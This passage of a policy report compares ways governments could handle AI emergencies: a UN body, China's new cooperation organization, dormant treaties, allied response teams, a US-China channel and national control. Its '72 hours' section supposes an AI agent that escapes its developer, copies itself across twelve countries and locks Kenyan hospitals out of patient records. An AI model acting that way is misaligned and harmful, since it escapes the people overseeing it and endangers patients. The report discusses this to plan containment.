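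He is right that setting up an international body takes years. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was not founded until July 1957, even though Washington and Moscow both came to support it. But the EU can enforce its AI law while diplomats negotiate, and European fines would not warn Kenya of an attack or send it an engineer. The body could also start as a small office inside an existing UN agency, which fits the call's request to "build on existing international mechanisms".

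### China's position

China wants international governance of AI and has started its own organisation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In November 2025, Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

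On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Under the agreement, the organisation will be independent, uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

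Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no duty to report incidents and no emergency role. But Chinese officials take AI emergencies seriously at home. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government-backed framework, updated that September, calls for more consensus on jointly tackling loss of control over AI.

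The Shanghai organisation could rival a UN body, with China's partners in the Shanghai organisation and most rich democracies in the UN body. Kazakhstan has joined both the Shanghai organisation and the Finnish-Norwegian call, so governments do not yet have to choose. If both efforts continue, they should at least use the same incident form and contact list.

### Agreements ready for signature

Chatham House recommends writing agreements before a crisis and leaving them dormant until governments need them. It argues that crises rarely produce new kinds of governance and more often push governments to adopt something that already exists.

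To be usable, a dormant agreement would need its main duties, technical terms and methods of implementation settled in advance. It would also need separate modules, so that governments could activate the part on biological weapons without the part on financial markets, and it should rely on enforcement bodies already operating. Governments could agree on "red lines" that activate particular duties, such as having to report the threat if someone used a model to design a biological weapon.

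Some plans would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks that AI causes, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for cross-border incidents.

Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had a draft years before they adopted the amendment in 2016. This is a weak precedent for an emergency, because no sudden crisis prompted the amendment and adoption came seven years after the first proposals in 2009. A better example is the set of voluntary nuclear guidelines that diplomats turned into two treaties after Chernobyl.

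Ratification can take years, but governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime. Syria did this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, about a month before the treaty took effect for it. Some constitutions require parliament to approve this first, so anyone drafting an AI agreement should find out beforehand which governments could apply it immediately.

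The main weakness of the draft is that governments may never use it, and Chatham House accepts that this would depend on political will at the time. It also suggests postponing hard questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until the approval stage, so governments might end up arguing about them in the middle of a crisis. They should settle beforehand at least who pays for emergency help and who may order a shutdown. Working from even an imperfect draft would be much quicker than starting from nothing, and the draft costs little to write.

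### Rapid-response teams from allied countries

Chatham House would also like AI safety institutes to form cross-border teams that diagnose a threat, help to contain it and coordinate governments. It thinks the institutes' international network is most likely to host them, because its members already test models together and several have agreements with developers. A formal crisis organisation may become feasible later. For now, Chatham House expects teams to work best among countries that already share intelligence, or within groups such as the G7, the EU and ASEAN.

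This proposal could be ready first because it would not need a treaty. Governments would have to widen the institutes' mandate, keep staff on call, and hire people with different skills, since someone who is good at testing a model in a laboratory may never have removed an intruder from a hospital network. Pairing the institutes with national incident response teams would solve much of that skills problem.

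The US government may find a group of allies easier to accept than a UN body. On 15 November, it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, on protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Six of the ten signatories were also founding members of the institutes' network. The declaration concerns economic security and does not create emergency teams, but it shows that the US government will make commitments about AI infrastructure with governments it chooses.

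An allied team would have no access to copies of a dangerous system in China, and Chinese officials might suspect it of spying. It might also neglect poor countries when several emergencies happened at once. Supporters can answer that the network is not only for rich countries, because Kenya was a founding member. The team could send its warnings to every government, including China's, even if it shared sensitive evidence only with members. Beijing would then know what to look for, although the warnings would not get Chinese servers disconnected.

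### Starting with the United States and China

Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover more dangerous models than an agreement among a hundred other governments. The incident channel they plan to set up could become the basis for such an agreement. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* noted that both governments worry about attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and agents that act without supervision.

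In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice and issued a joint statement warning that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. The signatories included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Zhang and colleagues record that the signatories asked governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

The Venice group wanted an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. Each country would adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure to the authorities and "tripwires" (signs of danger that require action). The group therefore supported wide membership as well as Chinese-American cooperation. The signatories did not speak for their governments, but some have influence. Xue, for example, has led an expert committee that advises China's government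 on AI governance.

A deal between only the United States and China would leave other countries dependent on what those two governments chose to tell them. Its supporters can point to the 1963 nuclear test ban. In July of that year, after years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries later joined. An AI agreement could expand in the same way if it gave other countries the right to join and to receive warnings. Some countries could still refuse to join, as France and China did in 1963 because they wanted to keep testing.

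### National control with voluntary cooperation

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it. He gave economic reasons, saying that the United States led the world in the technology, which was producing "extraordinary prosperity and growth", Asianet Newsable reported. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he also said he did not want to do anything that could destroy AI's potential. He acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that people should manage carefully.

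US officials had taken this position to the G20 well before Shenzhen. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press members not to create new institutions. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

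There is a stronger case for national control than the one Trump made. National governments have courts, police and legal power over companies, and voters can remove leaders who misuse these powers. Countries can also try different rules and drop the ones that fail, whereas a treaty is hard to change once a hundred governments have signed it. National governments can also act quickly, as the US government did in June when it cut off two Anthropic models in an evening.

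Voluntary cooperation failed Australia after the Medicare breach, when nobody was obliged to warn it. A defender of the American position could reply that Australia is now planning a national reporting law, and that other countries can do the same. But a foreign company might ignore such a law in a small country.

Trump objects to global rules on developing AI, but his planned channel with China suggests he accepts warnings about incidents. Other governments could therefore ask Washington for a wider duty to warn without asking it to accept limits on American models.

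G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The summit is very unlikely to create a new AI body. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the US presidency has reduced the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and put innovation at the centre of its AI agenda. Trump said Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), so the two leaders could use the meeting to settle rules for their channel. The G20 cannot bind its members, but it would be useful for the communiqué to ask them to name emergency contacts for AI.

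### The first 72 hours

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer in California and copies itself to rented servers in twelve countries, including the United States and China. It starts locking Kenyan hospitals out of their patient records. The table gives a fairly optimistic version of each response. The timings are estimates, since nobody has used any of these arrangements in an AI emergency.

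| Arrangement | First 6 hours | By hour 24 | By hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN body | Kenya reports the attack, and duty officers alert every member | The body's head convenes the host governments, and its experts explain how to find the copies | Most hosts have disconnected the servers, and the body refers any refusals to the Security Council |
| Dormant agreement | Kenya declares that the attack has crossed an agreed red line | Willing governments start to apply the agreement provisionally and preserve records | Those governments disconnect servers, while others wait for parliamentary approval |
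| Allied teams | Specialists examine the developer's records and work out how the agent spreads | Allies block it on their networks and send Kenya the signs to look for | Engineers help the hospitals, but copies in China may still be running |
| United States and China | Washington tells Beijing that the agent escaped by accident | Both governments order their cloud companies to search for copies | The copies in those two countries are off, while the other ten hosts may know little |
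| National control | The developer shuts down its own copies, and some governments act at home | Kenya calls the host governments one by one | Well-prepared hosts have acted, and Kenya is still trying to reach the others |

Under every arrangement, the host governments have to get the servers disconnected. The arrangements differ mainly in how soon those governments hear about the agent and whether they believe the warning. Governments could use several arrangements at once. An allied team could study the agent while the US government called the Chinese government, and the UN could pass the team's instructions to countries outside the alliance.

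### Must the developers' home states join?

Other treaties have had mixed results without the most powerful countries. The treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, and it has not led to the removal of any warheads. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines achieved more, even without the United States, Russia or China. The legal trade in those mines almost disappeared, although Russia later laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine.

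The 32 states that support the Finnish-Norwegian call could therefore warn one another, train response teams and require safeguards on models sold in their markets, all on their own. Some also control things that developers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Using such leverage would badly strain relations with Washington, so it is more useful as a reason for the United States to negotiate than as a threat.

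A body without the United States and China as members could not force an American or Chinese developer to shut down a model at home or hand over its records, so it would depend on the companies' goodwill for both. It makes sense to start work on warnings and assistance without the two countries, but a system for containing dangerous models needs them.

### Does wide membership cost speed?

Chatham House expects consensus-based forums to be too slow for an emergency, though it thinks they help governments agree on common terms beforehand. The Security Council's delays over Ebola and COVID-19 support the point about speed, but the Council has only fifteen members, so size alone does not explain the delays.

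A large organisation can be quick if most members do not have to vote. The IAEA has about 180 members, and its emergency centre can pass on a warning without asking any of them. In Heidi Hardt's study, the African Union started peace operations more quickly than the EU, though it had around twice as many members. One likely reason is that a council of 15 decides for the whole African Union, while the EU normally needs every government to agree.

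A UN body could include every country and still act quickly if its head could send alerts and call meetings on their own authority. Sanctions or compulsory shutdowns would need a vote, which wide membership would slow down. Governments that want both speed and legitimacy should write separate rules for the two kinds of decision.

### Can anyone check compliance?

Governments have often broken promises that others could not check. The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Inspectors can also miss violations, as the IAEA did before the 1991 Gulf War, when it checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty were more cautious and banned only the kinds of nuclear test that each side could detect from a distance.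 They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

Some promises governments make about AI are much easier to check than others. If a government promises to warn its neighbours within a day, investigators can later compare the date of the warning with the developer's records. If it promises to disconnect a server, the victim can see whether the attack from that address has stopped. A promise not to train a dangerous model is harder to verify. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from a building's power supply what its computers are doing. A copied model is easier to hide, because it can fit on a few hard drives.

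Chatham House mentions chips that would report where and how they are running, but says such technology does not yet exist at scale. Independent monitors could also watch how public AI services behave, but this would reveal little about models a company uses only internally. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several leading developers asked the US government in July to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Their request is good evidence that the tools are not ready, since they are among the people best placed to know.

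Compliance with a treaty that limits how capable models may become would be hard to check, which is a good argument against starting with one. That objection is weak against duties to warn, preserve records and help, because if a government broke them, others would soon notice. The United States also has the least reason to reject these duties.
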